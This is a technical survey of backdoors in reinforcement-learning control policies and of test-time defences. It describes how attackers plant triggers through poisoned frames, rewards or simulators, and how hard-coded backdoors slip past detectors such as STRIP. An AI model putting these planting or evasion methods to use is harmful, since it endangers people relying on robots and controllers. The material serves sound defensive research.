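# Test-time interventions for mitigating backdoors in learned control policies

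## Backdoored control policies and what a test-time defence changes

A control policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In robotics, game playing and network management, that rule is often a neural network. Engineers train the network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Whoever controls the training can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. A test-time intervention defends the running system by changing either the policy's input or the action it outputs, while leaving the network's parameters unchanged.

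### The loop a policy runs in

Much of the research on these attacks uses simulated walking robots that compete in pairs. In one game, Run to Goal, two humanoids with 17 joints each stand face to face on a flat field, and the first to reach its own finish line wins. At every time step, a robot's policy receives an observation (roughly, the positions of its own joints and of its opponent) and outputs an action, which is a push or pull for each joint. The simulator then moves both bodies and returns a reward. One full game is an episode. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over the episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and smaller values give later rewards less weight. Training aims to maximize the expected return, although researchers usually report the win rate for competitive games.

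A control policy and its environment form a closed loop. When the policy pushes at the robot's hip, the robot's posture changes, and the policy chooses its next push from an observation that includes the new posture. Each robot's observations also include its opponent's movements, so an attacker who controls one robot can influence the other's policy without tampering with its sensors or software.

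### Two policies in one network

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, write a backdoored policy as a switch between two ordinary ones:

$$\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{win}}(s), & s\in S_{\text{normal}}\\ \pi_{\text{fail}}(s), & s\in S_{\text{triggered}}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\pi_{\text{win}}$ is the competent policy the buyer believes she has, and $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ is the one the attacker wants to run. The two sets of states do not overlap. The attacker wants the return to drop as far as possible when the trigger is present, but it must otherwise stay within a small margin of what a clean policy would earn, or the buyer will notice.

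Chen and colleagues include the backdoor's activation status in the state, so the triggered set contains every step at which the backdoor is active, even if the trigger is no longer visible. A defence that checks only for the trigger could stop intervening while the failing policy is still choosing actions.

The policy $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ does not have to fail at the task either. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor whose triggered branch still pursues the full reward but breaks a safety constraint, for instance by driving through a hazard to reach the goal. Monitoring the reward alone would not reveal this behaviour.

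### A patch on the screen

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) were the first to demonstrate a backdoor in a deep reinforcement-learning agent, using six Atari video games. Their trigger is a 3×3 patch of pixels in the upper left corner of the screen. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call this type of trigger "instant" because a single observation is enough to set off the backdoor.

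To plant the backdoor, the attacker intercepts the data passing between the game and the learning agent during training and adds the patch to a frame at regular intervals. On half of the patched frames, the attacker forces a chosen target action and sets the reward to +1, the maximum. On the other half, the attacker forces a different action and sets the reward to −1. Both rewards are needed because the training algorithm reinforces an action for doing better than the average action in the same state. If every action on a patched frame earned a high reward, the network would learn to value patched frames without preferring any one action. An attacker who cannot force actions can still succeed by altering the frames and the rewards. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million frames, or 0.025%, was enough.

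The resulting agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In the game Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues showed the patch continuously and counted the frames until the agent lost a life. The backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26 frames on average, while a normally trained agent lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 frames and the normal one 613, a difference well within the variation between runs.

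The patch changes only the policy's input. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for controllers in mobile radio networks, defines the altered state that the policy acts on as $s_t^\dagger = s_t + f(s_{0:t})$, where $f$ is the attacker's trigger function. The environment still evolves from the true state $s_t$, so the patch affects it only when it causes the policy to act wrongly.

### An opponent who stands still

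Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, moved the trigger from the policy's input into the opponent's behaviour. Their attack works on the walking-robot games, and the trigger is a sequence of opponent actions, in this case staying still for a while. Yu and colleagues class such multi-step triggers as sequential. Chen and colleagues treat an image patch as the special case of a trigger with length 1.

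The attacker builds the backdoor in three stages. First, the attacker holds the opponent's behaviour fixed and trains a robot on its reward with the sign reversed, plus a small penalty for every step, so that it learns to fail quickly. In humanoid Run to Goal, this policy failed in about 54 steps, compared with 110 for a robot that took no action. Next, the attacker hard-codes the switch to this policy, using a "triggered" flag, and records many games between the hard-coded robot and an opponent who sometimes performs the trigger. Finally, the attacker trains a single network to imitate the recorded robot without receiving the flag as an input. This last stage hides the switch from a buyer, who could spot a suspicious branch in code but not one encoded in the network's weights.

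The victim needs a network with memory, an LSTM, because the opponent soon starts moving again and the victim must keep failing afterwards. This memory fades within hundreds of steps, so the attacker wants the victim to fail quickly.

Wang and colleagues measured these win rates over 1,000 games in each environment:

| Game | Normal robot | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
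| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoid) | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo (humanoid) | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

When nobody triggers the backdoor, the backdoored robot performs almost as well as a clean one in three of the games, but its win rate in Sumo is about seven percentage points lower. The trigger can also lower the win rate by causing more ties rather than more losses. In humanoid Run to Goal, it cut losses from 52.2% to 20.8% and raised ties from 0.7% to 69.3%. Longer triggers worked better but were easier for a human to notice. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim's win rate was 27.8% when the trigger was five steps of standing still and 0% when it was thirty.

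Later attacks need less control over training. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, hid the attack in the simulator a victim trains on, without access to the rewards. When the agent does not take the target action in a triggered state, the simulator executes random actions for the next several steps, so taking the target action becomes the better strategy. In the first such transfer to physical hardware, the backdoor made a real wheeled robot accelerate into another vehicle at a crossing. One of the attacks in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) edits the parameters of a policy after training is finished.

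### Harm that builds up over steps

When a backdoor fools an image classifier, it produces one wrong label and doesn't affect the next image, but a robot that leans the wrong way begins its next step off balance. Wang and colleagues cite this difference to explain why their trigger has to set off a series of wrong actions, since a single one will rarely lose a game. The Breakout numbers are consistent with this. Twenty frames is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, so the triggered agent typically misses the first ball it should have returned.

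The delay gives a defender some time to intervene before the damage is final, but the clearest sign of damage, a drop in reward, also comes late. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the accumulated rewards of triggered and normal robots in three of the walking games and found that the two could be reliably distinguished only after about 40 steps. If a humanoid takes about 54 steps to fail, that leaves little time to prevent the failure. The comparison is rough because the opponents in the two experiments behaved differently. Still, it is a good reason for run-time detectors to check observations, activations or action probabilities before reward.

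Switching the backdoor off does not undo its earlier effects. If a robot is already toppling when the normal policy regains control, the policy has to start from a posture that may never have appeared in its training.

### What a defender may have

Published defences differ widely in the access they assume the defender has. The least demanding assumption is black-box access, where the defender can only feed the policy an observation and record the action. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, assume this plus a clean environment, where the defender knows that no trigger will appear. The defender runs the policy there to collect clean rollouts, which are recordings of normal behaviour to compare against later. *ORAN-DEFEND* likewise rules out retraining and inspecting the policy, and assumes a store of clean states, 2,048 by default. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep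 Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, also give the defender the network's weights, and with them its hidden activations, the intermediate values it computes between observation and action.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *SHINE* that clean rollouts are often hard to obtain. For a self-driving car, the defender would need a simulator of real roads and traffic, which a policy's buyer usually can't build and would have to get from a specialist supplier. Once that supplier releases the simulator, attackers can use it too. The malicious simulator of Rathbun and colleagues is a concrete example of the risk.

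Such a simulator is also more useful than a set of recordings, because the defender can start it from the robot's current state and try several actions before choosing one. Chen and colleagues rely on this ability and require neither clean data nor weights. They justify requiring a simulator by noting that safety-critical industries already test controllers in simulation before release.

The most demanding assumption is that the defender can retrain the policy. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes the defender has the policy, its value network (a second network that estimates future return), a clean environment, and enough computing power to fine-tune the policy but not to train one from scratch. Yuan and colleagues also retrain the policy, but without a clean environment.

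Many buyers cannot do this. Training a policy takes large amounts of interaction data, careful reward design and much trial and error over settings, which is why people buy or download policies. Some vendors expose a policy only through an interface that accepts observations and returns actions, so the buyer has no weights to update. Others supply models so large that retraining costs too much. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the user lacks the resources.

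The benchmarks do little to support the point about cost. Kiourti and colleagues trained an Atari agent in about 2.4 hours on a machine with four consumer graphics cards. A defender who has a simulator good enough to plan in also already has much of what fine-tuning requires. The case for leaving the weights alone is strongest when the buyer cannot access the weights or the model is very large, but most of the experiments meet neither condition.

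### Detector, gate and replacement

A defence that acts only when a trigger is active has three working parts. The detector computes a score at each step for how suspicious the situation looks. The gate turns that score into a decision, $g_t = 1$ to step in and $g_t = 0$ to stay out. The replacement is whatever the defence supplies when it steps in. If the replacement is an action $a'_t$, the robot executes

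$$\tilde a_t = \begin{cases} a'_t, & g_t = 1\\ \pi(o_t), & g_t = 0\end{cases}$$

where $o_t$ is the observation. A step on which the robot executes something other than the policy's unaided choice is an override. The replacement may instead be a repaired observation, in which case the original policy still picks the action, from cleaner input.

Designers combine the parts in different ways. Yu and colleagues score the policy's action probabilities, open the gate after a run of consecutive steps looks abnormal, and then, with a set probability, replace the policy's action with one recorded under normal conditions. Chen and colleagues check the opponent's latest move against known trigger moves and plan a new action in the simulator. Vyas and colleagues focus on the detector and suggest that a car could hand control to its human driver. Bharti and colleagues use no gate and instead project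 observed states onto a "safe subspace" estimated from clean data, assuming that triggers lie outside it.

Each part can fail separately. A false alarm is an override with no trigger present, and it reduces clean performance whenever the replacement is worse than what the policy would have done. A miss is a triggered step with no override. Requiring several suspicious steps in a row before overriding reduces false alarms, but the failing policy keeps acting during those steps. If the replacement makes the robot fall, even perfect detection does not help.

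### Three kinds of drift

Researchers use the word "drift" for three different quantities, which makes some claims for test-time defences sound stronger than they are. One is parameter drift, a gradual, unintended change in a controller's weights or gains. Chen and colleagues mean this when they argue that their method stays stable over long runs, because it updates no parameters and so cannot accumulate the errors that continual fine-tuning or a self-adjusting controller might. Another is trajectory drift, a growing distance between the states a system visits and the states it would have visited under clean behaviour. Chen and colleagues also use "drift" in this sense, to describe how a triggered robot moves steadily further from its normal course.

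Behavioural drift, a term from Yu and colleagues, measures how far a policy's action probabilities depart from those recorded in clean operation, relative to their usual spread. They report that backdoored policies show this drift even when no trigger is present, which makes it useful as evidence of tampering.

Freezing the weights prevents parameter drift but does not directly prevent other kinds of drift. Suppose a defence overrides one hip movement of the Run to Goal robot on a false alarm, and the robot lands half a pace to the left of where it otherwise would have. The weights are unchanged, and the action probabilities in the new posture may look normal, but every later step starts from a different place. Whether the gap then closes or widens depends on the robot's physics, the opponent, and how well the original policy recovers from positions its own actions did not produce.

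## Detecting an active trigger while the policy runs

A run-time detector has to score each step before the control loop needs the next action. It can use everything the robot has observed and done so far, but not what happens next or the final reward.

Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by working on finished episodes. They fit a model that predicts an episode's final reward from its steps and gives each step a weight. In a lost game, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger. The method can identify a trigger so that the policy can unlearn it, but it cannot prevent the loss of the game in which the trigger appeared.

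A single step is hard to judge because a triggered action can look ordinary by itself. A running humanoid leans forward on many steps and falls only if it keeps leaning. But a detector has little time to wait for more evidence. Guo and Huang found that a backdoored agent typically needs at least seven malicious steps in a row to fail at an Atari game, and ten in the walking-robot games.

Yu and colleagues track behavioural drift, and Chen and colleagues find trigger moves offline. A detector can also examine the observation itself. *ORAN-DEFEND* measures how far an observation lies outside the subspace of clean ones.

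### Blending the observation with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a run-time detector for image classifiers that relies on most backdoor triggers working on any image. In the paper's example, a network that classifies handwritten digits outputs 7 whenever a small square appears in the corner. The detector blends copies of the incoming image, such as an 8, with other digits drawn at random from a set of clean images. The network's predictions vary across the blends if the square is absent but stay at 7 if it is present, because the square remains visible in every blend and outweighs the rest of the image.

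The detector measures this variation as entropy, averaged over $N$ blended copies:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$ for the $n$-th copy. A low entropy $H$ suggests that the image contains a trigger. The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger, by computing $H$ for many clean images and choosing the value that only 1% of them fall below. On a set of small color photographs, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was less than 0.00000001, so a threshold between these values separated the two sets without error.

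The method adds computation. In a test on traffic signs, ten blended copies were enough, and processing them took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original prediction. The method also depends on the trigger working on images of every class. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may evade detection with a trigger that works only on certain classes.

A defender can use STRIP on a control policy by replacing the class probabilities with action probabilities. Guo and Huang did this for three Atari games in which a patch of pixels forces one fixed action. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. STRIP averaged 0.900, the highest of any method they tried on this attack. It could not help in the walking-robot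 games because the trigger there is an opponent's behaviour, so there is no patch to preserve in the blends.

### How PolicyGuard scores a step

PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang's detector, covers both kinds of trigger and, unlike STRIP, does not need the action probabilities. Its score measures how far the robot's recent behaviour is from anything in a set of clean recordings.

Guo and Huang recorded 20,000 trigger-free episodes per game, each up to 200 steps long. A recurrent network then processes each episode in order. At step $t$, it combines the current observation and action with its memory of the earlier steps and outputs a vector $h_t$ that summarizes the episode so far. Two steps with the same posture and push can therefore have different summaries if different events led up to them. The vector at the last step, $h_T$, summarizes the whole episode.

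Next, the defender fits a Gaussian process to these summaries. This is a statistical model that outputs a variance along with each prediction, as a measure of how unsure the prediction is. The variance is small near data the model has already fitted and grows with distance from it. Guo and Huang train the model to predict the episode's final reward, but at run time they ignore the prediction and use only the variance. Their model adds together two parts, one comparing individual steps and the other comparing whole episodes. Both measure similarity with the same kind of function:

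$$k(h,h')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}\right)$$

This equals 1 when two summaries are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. Comparing every new step with millions of recorded ones would take too long, so the model learns a much smaller set of reference points that represent clean behaviour. The score for step $t$ is then

$$U_t = k_{tt}-\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t+\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}K^{-1}\Sigma K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t$$

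The first term, $k_{tt}$, is the uncertainty the model would have with no data. The vector $\mathbf{k}_t$ holds the similarities between the current step and the reference points, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the reference points. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that nearby reference points remove. The third adds some back because the model's values at those points are also uncertain, with covariance $\Sigma$. If the current step resembles none of the reference points, $\mathbf{k}_t$ is close to zero and the score stays near its maximum.

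The model cannot summarize a whole episode before it ends, so PolicyGuard builds pseudo-trajectories. Each one joins the steps so far, $x_1,\dots,x_t$, to the steps from $t+1$ onwards of a recorded clean episode. PolicyGuard does this with many different recordings, computes the variance at step $t$ for each, and averages the middle half of the variances so that a few odd recordings don't dominate. Detection was best with 64 or more recordings and noticeably worse with fewer.

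These futures are artificial. For example, a recorded humanoid may be upright at step $t+1$ when the real one is halfway to the ground at step $t$. But clean steps also get mismatched futures, and the method only requires clean and triggered steps to have different scores.

Guo and Huang also prove that triggered steps have higher expected scores than clean ones, but the proof assumes that the recurrent network places triggered steps farther from the reference points by a fixed margin. Because this assumes most of what a defender would want proved, the experiments matter more than the theorem.

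The test set contained 10,000 steps, half of them triggered, from policies that Guo and Huang had not used to fit PolicyGuard. They took triggered steps only from the first four steps after the backdoor became active, when an intervention could still prevent the failure. PolicyGuard's AUROC averaged 0.856 for patch triggers in three Atari games and 0.859 for opponent triggers in four walking-robot games. Its weakest result was 0.766, for four-legged robots in Run to Goal. SHINE, Yuan and colleagues' method, averaged 0.819 and 0.796 respectively, even though it was given complete episodes.

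PolicyGuard's accuracy dropped significantly when Guo and Huang added random noise above magnitude 0.2 to the observations. All their tests were in simulation, and they list noisy real sensors as an open problem. When an attacker disguised the malicious actions as near-normal ones, the backdoor worked only after more than 40% of training was poisoned. At that point, the robot played noticeably worse without the trigger, and its triggered steps scored well above normal.

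### Backdoors written as an if-statement

When the buyer has only black-box access, an attacker can skip the last stage of Wang and colleagues' attack, the one that hides the switch in a network's weights. The product can then contain two separate policies and an ordinary if-statement that runs the failing one when the trigger is present. Guo and Huang call this a hard-coded backdoor and repeated their tests on it. The table gives the average AUROC for each method:

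| Method | Patch, learned backdoor | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent, learned backdoor | Opponent, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

STRIP fell from the best result on patch triggers to slightly below chance. Guo and Huang attribute such failures to the hard-coded backdoor bypassing the policy's learned parameters. STRIP probably fails because the backdoor's if-statement checks for exact pixel values and stops firing as soon as the detector blends in another image. The competent policy then handles all the blended copies, and its answers vary as they would for a clean frame. A trained network, by contrast, responds to a faint or partly covered patch almost as strongly as to a clear one, so its answers stay constant across the blends.

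PolicyCleanse, which searches for an opponent's trigger moves by optimization, also dropped to chance, from 0.718 to 0.503. A backdoor implemented as an if-statement does not respond to moves that only nearly match the trigger, so nothing guides the search toward it.

PolicyGuard and SHINE both model what the robot did, so they do not depend on how the attacker implemented the switch. This makes them better suited to a policy behind a vendor's interface, where the buyer cannot rule out a hard-coded backdoor.

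### Reading the network's hidden activations

A defender who has the network's weights can also examine its internals. Vyas and colleagues did this because some triggers are hard to distinguish from ordinary observations. Their trigger in Breakout was a missing tile in the wall of bricks. Gaps in the wall are normal, but the game's rules make this particular one practically impossible. Bharti and colleagues' defence, which removes unfamiliar components from the observation, did not remove the trigger.

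Vyas and colleagues then tested, in a different game, whether the trigger was easier to detect in the activations. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding a wall of lava with one gap. Each level also has three extra lava squares in varying positions. When these squares line up with the wall to form a cross, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. Many of the 256 neurons they examined had significantly different activations when the cross was in view than when the goal was.

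The detector built by Vyas and colleagues records, for each of 64 neurons, the range that contains the middle 96% of activations over 10,000 clean episodes. It then counts how many activations fall outside their neuron's range and flags the episode if the count exceeds a threshold. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Vyas and colleagues found that version by comparing nine detectors at 80 thresholds each on episodes whose triggers they already knew, and a real defender has no such episodes to tune on. The detector also classifies whole episodes, so these rates do not indicate whether it would have raised the alarm before the agent stepped into the lava.

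### Robot arms on unfamiliar tasks

Later work applies activation-based detection to much larger policies, such as vision-language-action models. In these models, one network receives camera images and a written instruction, such as to put two cans in a basket, and outputs a short series of arm movements. The arm executes them, and the model runs again. Each run is called a query. These models are supposed to handle tasks they were not trained on, so a detector that treats anything unfamiliar as suspicious can mistake a new task for a trigger.

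*TMT* (2026) uses two detectors that run side by side, both fitted to clean recordings. A vision-language-action model first turns its images and instruction into vectors called tokens, then passes them through a stack of layers. One detector examines the tokens as they enter the stack, and the other examines how they change from layer to layer.

The token detector is a small network $f$ trained to separate clean tokens from noise. In training, it receives a mixture $Z=(1-t)X+t\epsilon$ of clean tokens $X$ and random noise $\epsilon$, along with the average token $c$ from the previous query, and learns to predict $\epsilon-X$. At run time the detector adds no noise, so $t=0$ and $Z=X$. Since the noise averages to zero, the ideal prediction is then $-X$. The score is the squared error of the actual prediction,

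$$s=\frac{\lVert X+f(X,0;c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the length of each. The error should be small for tokens like those in the clean recordings and larger for others.

The layer detector learns to predict how the tokens change between neighbouring layers, $H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell$, from their values $H_\ell$ at the lower layer. A trigger that switches the model to different behaviour should disturb these changes at some layer. The detector monitors a single pair of layers, and its score is the average prediction error of the worst-predicted tokens. The system raises an alarm if either detector's score exceeds its own threshold.

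The method chooses which pair of layers to monitor only after an attack has occurred. The token detector must first flag a suspicious run on a familiar task, and the layer detector must confirm it. The system then picks the pair with the most abnormal error in that run. This step needs no human label, but the published results on unfamiliar tasks are for a robot that has already encountered the trigger once.

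The main experiment fitted the detectors to three tasks from a simulated set of ten and tested them on other tasks, using three attacks. The rates are per run, and a run counts as flagged if any query raises an alarm. The delay is the average number of queries between the trigger's appearance and the alarm.

| Attack | Trigger and effect | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs flagged | Delay | Detected by STRIP |
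|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch; the task fails | 100% | 0.57% | 0 | 22.57% |
| GoBA | A physical box; the arm picks up the box instead | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 | 4.00% |
| DropVLA | A red dot and the word "carefully"; the gripper opens | 73.60% | 0% | 5.68 | 0.80% |

GoBA is difficult to detect because the policy performs each movement competently and only the goal is wrong. On familiar tasks, the token detector alone caught 95.4% of GoBA runs and the layer detector caught 88.8%. On unfamiliar tasks, the token detector caught 0.57% and the layer detector caught 83.43%, so almost all of the system's ability to generalize comes from the changes between layers.

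Detection delay matters as well as detection rate. DropVLA makes the gripper open at the wrong moment, so an alarm nearly six queries later may come after the arm has dropped what it was holding. The average delay also excludes the quarter of triggered runs with no alarm.

*TMT* also tests its system on a real robot arm, using two tasks for fitting and two for testing. The system detected every GoBA run and flagged no clean ones. A much simpler detector that uses only the robot's physical state did equally well, so the trial is weak evidence for the more elaborate design. STRIP was left out because running the model on many altered copies of each image was too slow for controlling the arm. The simulated comparison also included the *TrustVLA* detector (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which monitors the model's uncertainty about each token at each layer.

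### From a score to an alarm

STRIP had an AUROC of 0.94 against GoBA on unfamiliar tasks but caught only 4% of triggered runs. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks triggered cases as more suspicious than clean ones across all thresholds. A gate needs a single threshold, which the defender must set from clean recordings. If clean scores on new tasks differ from those in the recordings, or if the defender chooses a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, a detector can rank cases well and still almost never raise an alarm.

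A detector can separate normal from abnormal behavior well and still raise its alarm too late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors on disturbances such as delayed observations, which are faults rather than backdoors. The detector with the highest AUROC took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score seen in clean validation data. Most abnormal scores were higher than clean scores from the same point in an episode, but they stayed below the threshold until late. An alarm that slow would come too late for a backdoored humanoid that fails in 54 steps.

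Lowering the detection threshold shortens the delay in detecting an active trigger but produces more false alarms. Better engineering can improve this trade-off but cannot remove it. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) studies the general problem of detecting a change in a stream of data. It proves a lower bound on the delay of any detector that keeps false alarms and late detections below chosen levels.

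### Ninety-nine false alarms for fifteen hits

Guo and Huang report error rates at a fixed threshold for one attack, Q-Incept, which Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) introduced in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Q-Incept keeps rewards within a game's normal range, whereas earlier attacks often relied on rewards outside it, which a victim can clip or notice. It finds steps in the training data where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the observation, and replaces the recorded action with the attacker's target action, so the agent learns to expect good results from that action whenever the trigger appears.

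In Pong, PolicyGuard flagged 75.3% of triggered steps (its recall) and 10.1% of clean steps (its false-positive rate). Suppose a deployed agent runs for 1,000 steps and the trigger is active on 20 of them. The detector catches about $20\times0.753\approx15$ triggered steps and misses five. It also flags about $980\times0.101\approx99$ clean steps, so only 13% of its 114 flags are correct. The same calculation for Breakout gives 16 correct flags and 95 false ones.

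In general, if a fraction $p$ of steps are triggered, the probability that a flag is correct is

$$P(\text{triggered}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

where $r$ is the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. In a balanced test set like the one Guo and Huang used for their main results, $p=0.5$, and the same error rates would make 88% of flags correct. At $p=0.02$, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10.1% to about 1.5%, with no loss of recall, before even half the flags were correct. If the trigger never appears, every flag is a false alarm.

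*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits the usefulness of software that watches computer networks for break-ins, because attacks are so rare compared with normal traffic. A control policy presents a similar problem, since it may run for weeks between triggers while making many decisions a second.

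The robot-arm results count whole runs, so their advantage is smaller than it first appears. If 20 of 1,000 runs contained the GoBA trigger, *TMT*'s rates would give about 17 correct detections and 84 false alarms, a ratio close to PolicyGuard's. The burden on the user would still be far lighter. A factory may tolerate stopping one clean run in twelve for a human to check, but it could not tolerate interrupting one clean step in ten.

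One remedy is to respond only after several flags in a row. If PolicyGuard's errors on successive steps were independent, three consecutive false flags would begin about once in 1,000 clean steps, because $0.101^3\approx0.001$. But the three-flag rule would fail to respond by the seventh triggered step about one time in five, and seven malicious steps can be enough to lose an Atari game. The actual reduction in false alarms is probably smaller, because successive scores share almost all of their history and unusual-looking clean steps tend to occur together.

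A defence that overrides the policy on every flag will therefore mostly do so when the policy is working properly. Guo and Huang suggest that a user could respond to a flag with a safe default action. In Pong, if that default were to hold the paddle still, the agent would hold still on about a tenth of its clean steps. The default action has to be nearly as good as the policy's own choice in ordinary play, because most overrides will happen then.

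Overrides could also raise the false-alarm rate. PolicyGuard scores each step by its distance from clean recordings, which contain only actions the original policy chose. After an override, the history includes an action the policy would not have taken and a position it might not have reached, so the next clean step may look more suspicious and prompt another override. Guo and Huang measured their error rates on trajectories without interventions, so the 10.1% does not include this effect.

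## Searching for triggers in simulation and replanning the action

Most of the detectors described so far compare each step with recordings of normal behaviour. Plan2Cleanse, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no recordings. Before deployment, the defender runs the policy in a simulator and searches for opponent moves that make it fail. During play, the defence compares the opponent's moves with those found in the search. When a move is similar enough, the defence simulates several hundred possible replacements for the policy's next action and executes the one with the best result.

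### Searching over the opponent's moves

The search treats the backdoored policy as part of the environment and the opponent as the player. It looks for the sequence of opponent actions that costs the policy the most reward:

$$\max_{a^{\text{adv}}_{1:T}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the policy's own reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the length of the sequence, 10 steps for humanoids and 60 for four-legged robots. Trying every sequence is impossible because a humanoid opponent sets 17 joints at every step, each to any value in a range.

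Engineers use a similar search to test safety-critical systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes an adversary that learns to choose disturbances in a simulator. It earns reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances, so it converges on the most likely path to a failure. Plan2Cleanse does not weight its search toward likely events, which suits backdoors because an attacker wants a trigger that ordinary play rarely produces.

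Chen and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of game states connected by opponent actions. In each round, the search walks from the starting state to the edge of the tree and adds a new opponent action there. The simulator plays that action against the policy's response, then continues to depth $T$ to estimate how much more reward the policy will lose. Later rounds concentrate on the branches where the policy has done worst.

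The rule for picking a new action comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization*. With probability $\omega$, the search draws an action at random from the whole range. Otherwise it draws one from the neighbourhood of the best action it has tried in that state. This neighbourhood is a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that action than to any other action tried there:

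$$\mathcal V(a^{(i)})=\{a:\lVert a-a^{(i)}\rVert\le\lVert a-a^{(j)}\rVert\ \text{for all } j\ne i\}$$

As the search tries more actions near the best one, the cell shrinks and the sampling narrows. The program can sample from the cell without computing its boundaries by drawing random points and discarding any that lie closer to another tried action than to the best one. This saves much computation when actions have many dimensions. Kim and colleagues tested the rule on functions with up to 20 dimensions.

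After each simulation, the search updates the scores along the path it took:

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow -r_t+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

The score of an opponent action is the immediate loss it causes plus the loss from the most damaging continuation found so far. Averaging over continuations would hide a trigger that needs several exact moves in a row, because most continuations of its first move are harmless.

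Kim and colleagues note that taking the maximum is enough in their setting because transitions are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a noisy environment, a single chance failure can give a harmless action a high score that later rounds never correct. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by replaying each candidate and keeping only those that reliably cause a failure. When they added random noise to the rewards, the detection rate barely changed and the search produced no false positives in 100,000 evaluation episodes. However, they did not add noise to the robots' movements, which would make transitions non-deterministic and so violate Kim and colleagues' condition.

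What counts as a failure depends on the game. A humanoid has to fall over, which the program recognizes from a sudden drop in its centre of mass. A four-legged robot rarely falls, so Chen and colleagues use its lost reward instead. They run 500 random opponent sequences and accept a candidate if it costs the robot more than

$$\text{median}+4\times1.4826\times\text{MAD}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the 500 losses from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

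### Marking dangerous moves and states

The search produces a tree of states in which some opponent actions lead to a confirmed failure. Plan2Cleanse marks the last state on each path to failure as dangerous, along with a fixed number of states before it. Marking the earlier states allows the defence to act before the opponent has completed the trigger.

During play, the gate opens if the opponent's current action falls inside the Voronoi cell of a known trigger action. The check is quick because it only measures distances to stored actions. The range of actions that open the gate depends on how thoroughly the search explored. Voronoi cells cover the whole action space, so a trigger action with few neighbours has a large cell that may include ordinary moves. Chen and colleagues do not report a run-time false-alarm or miss rate for this gate, although their clean Atari scores did not change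 when they switched the defence on.

### Checking an Atari screen patch by patch

For a patch trigger in an Atari game, Plan2Cleanse searches for a location on the screen, since the trigger involves no opponent or sequence. It divides each frame into a 7×7 grid of cells, each 12 pixels wide. It then replaces one cell at a time with a fill based on the surrounding pixels and records the policy's action on each altered frame. If exactly one cell changes the action when replaced, that cell gets a vote. Frames where no cell or several cells change the action are discarded. After many frames, the cell with the most votes is the suspected location of the trigger, and Plan2Cleanse uses it to decide when to replan.

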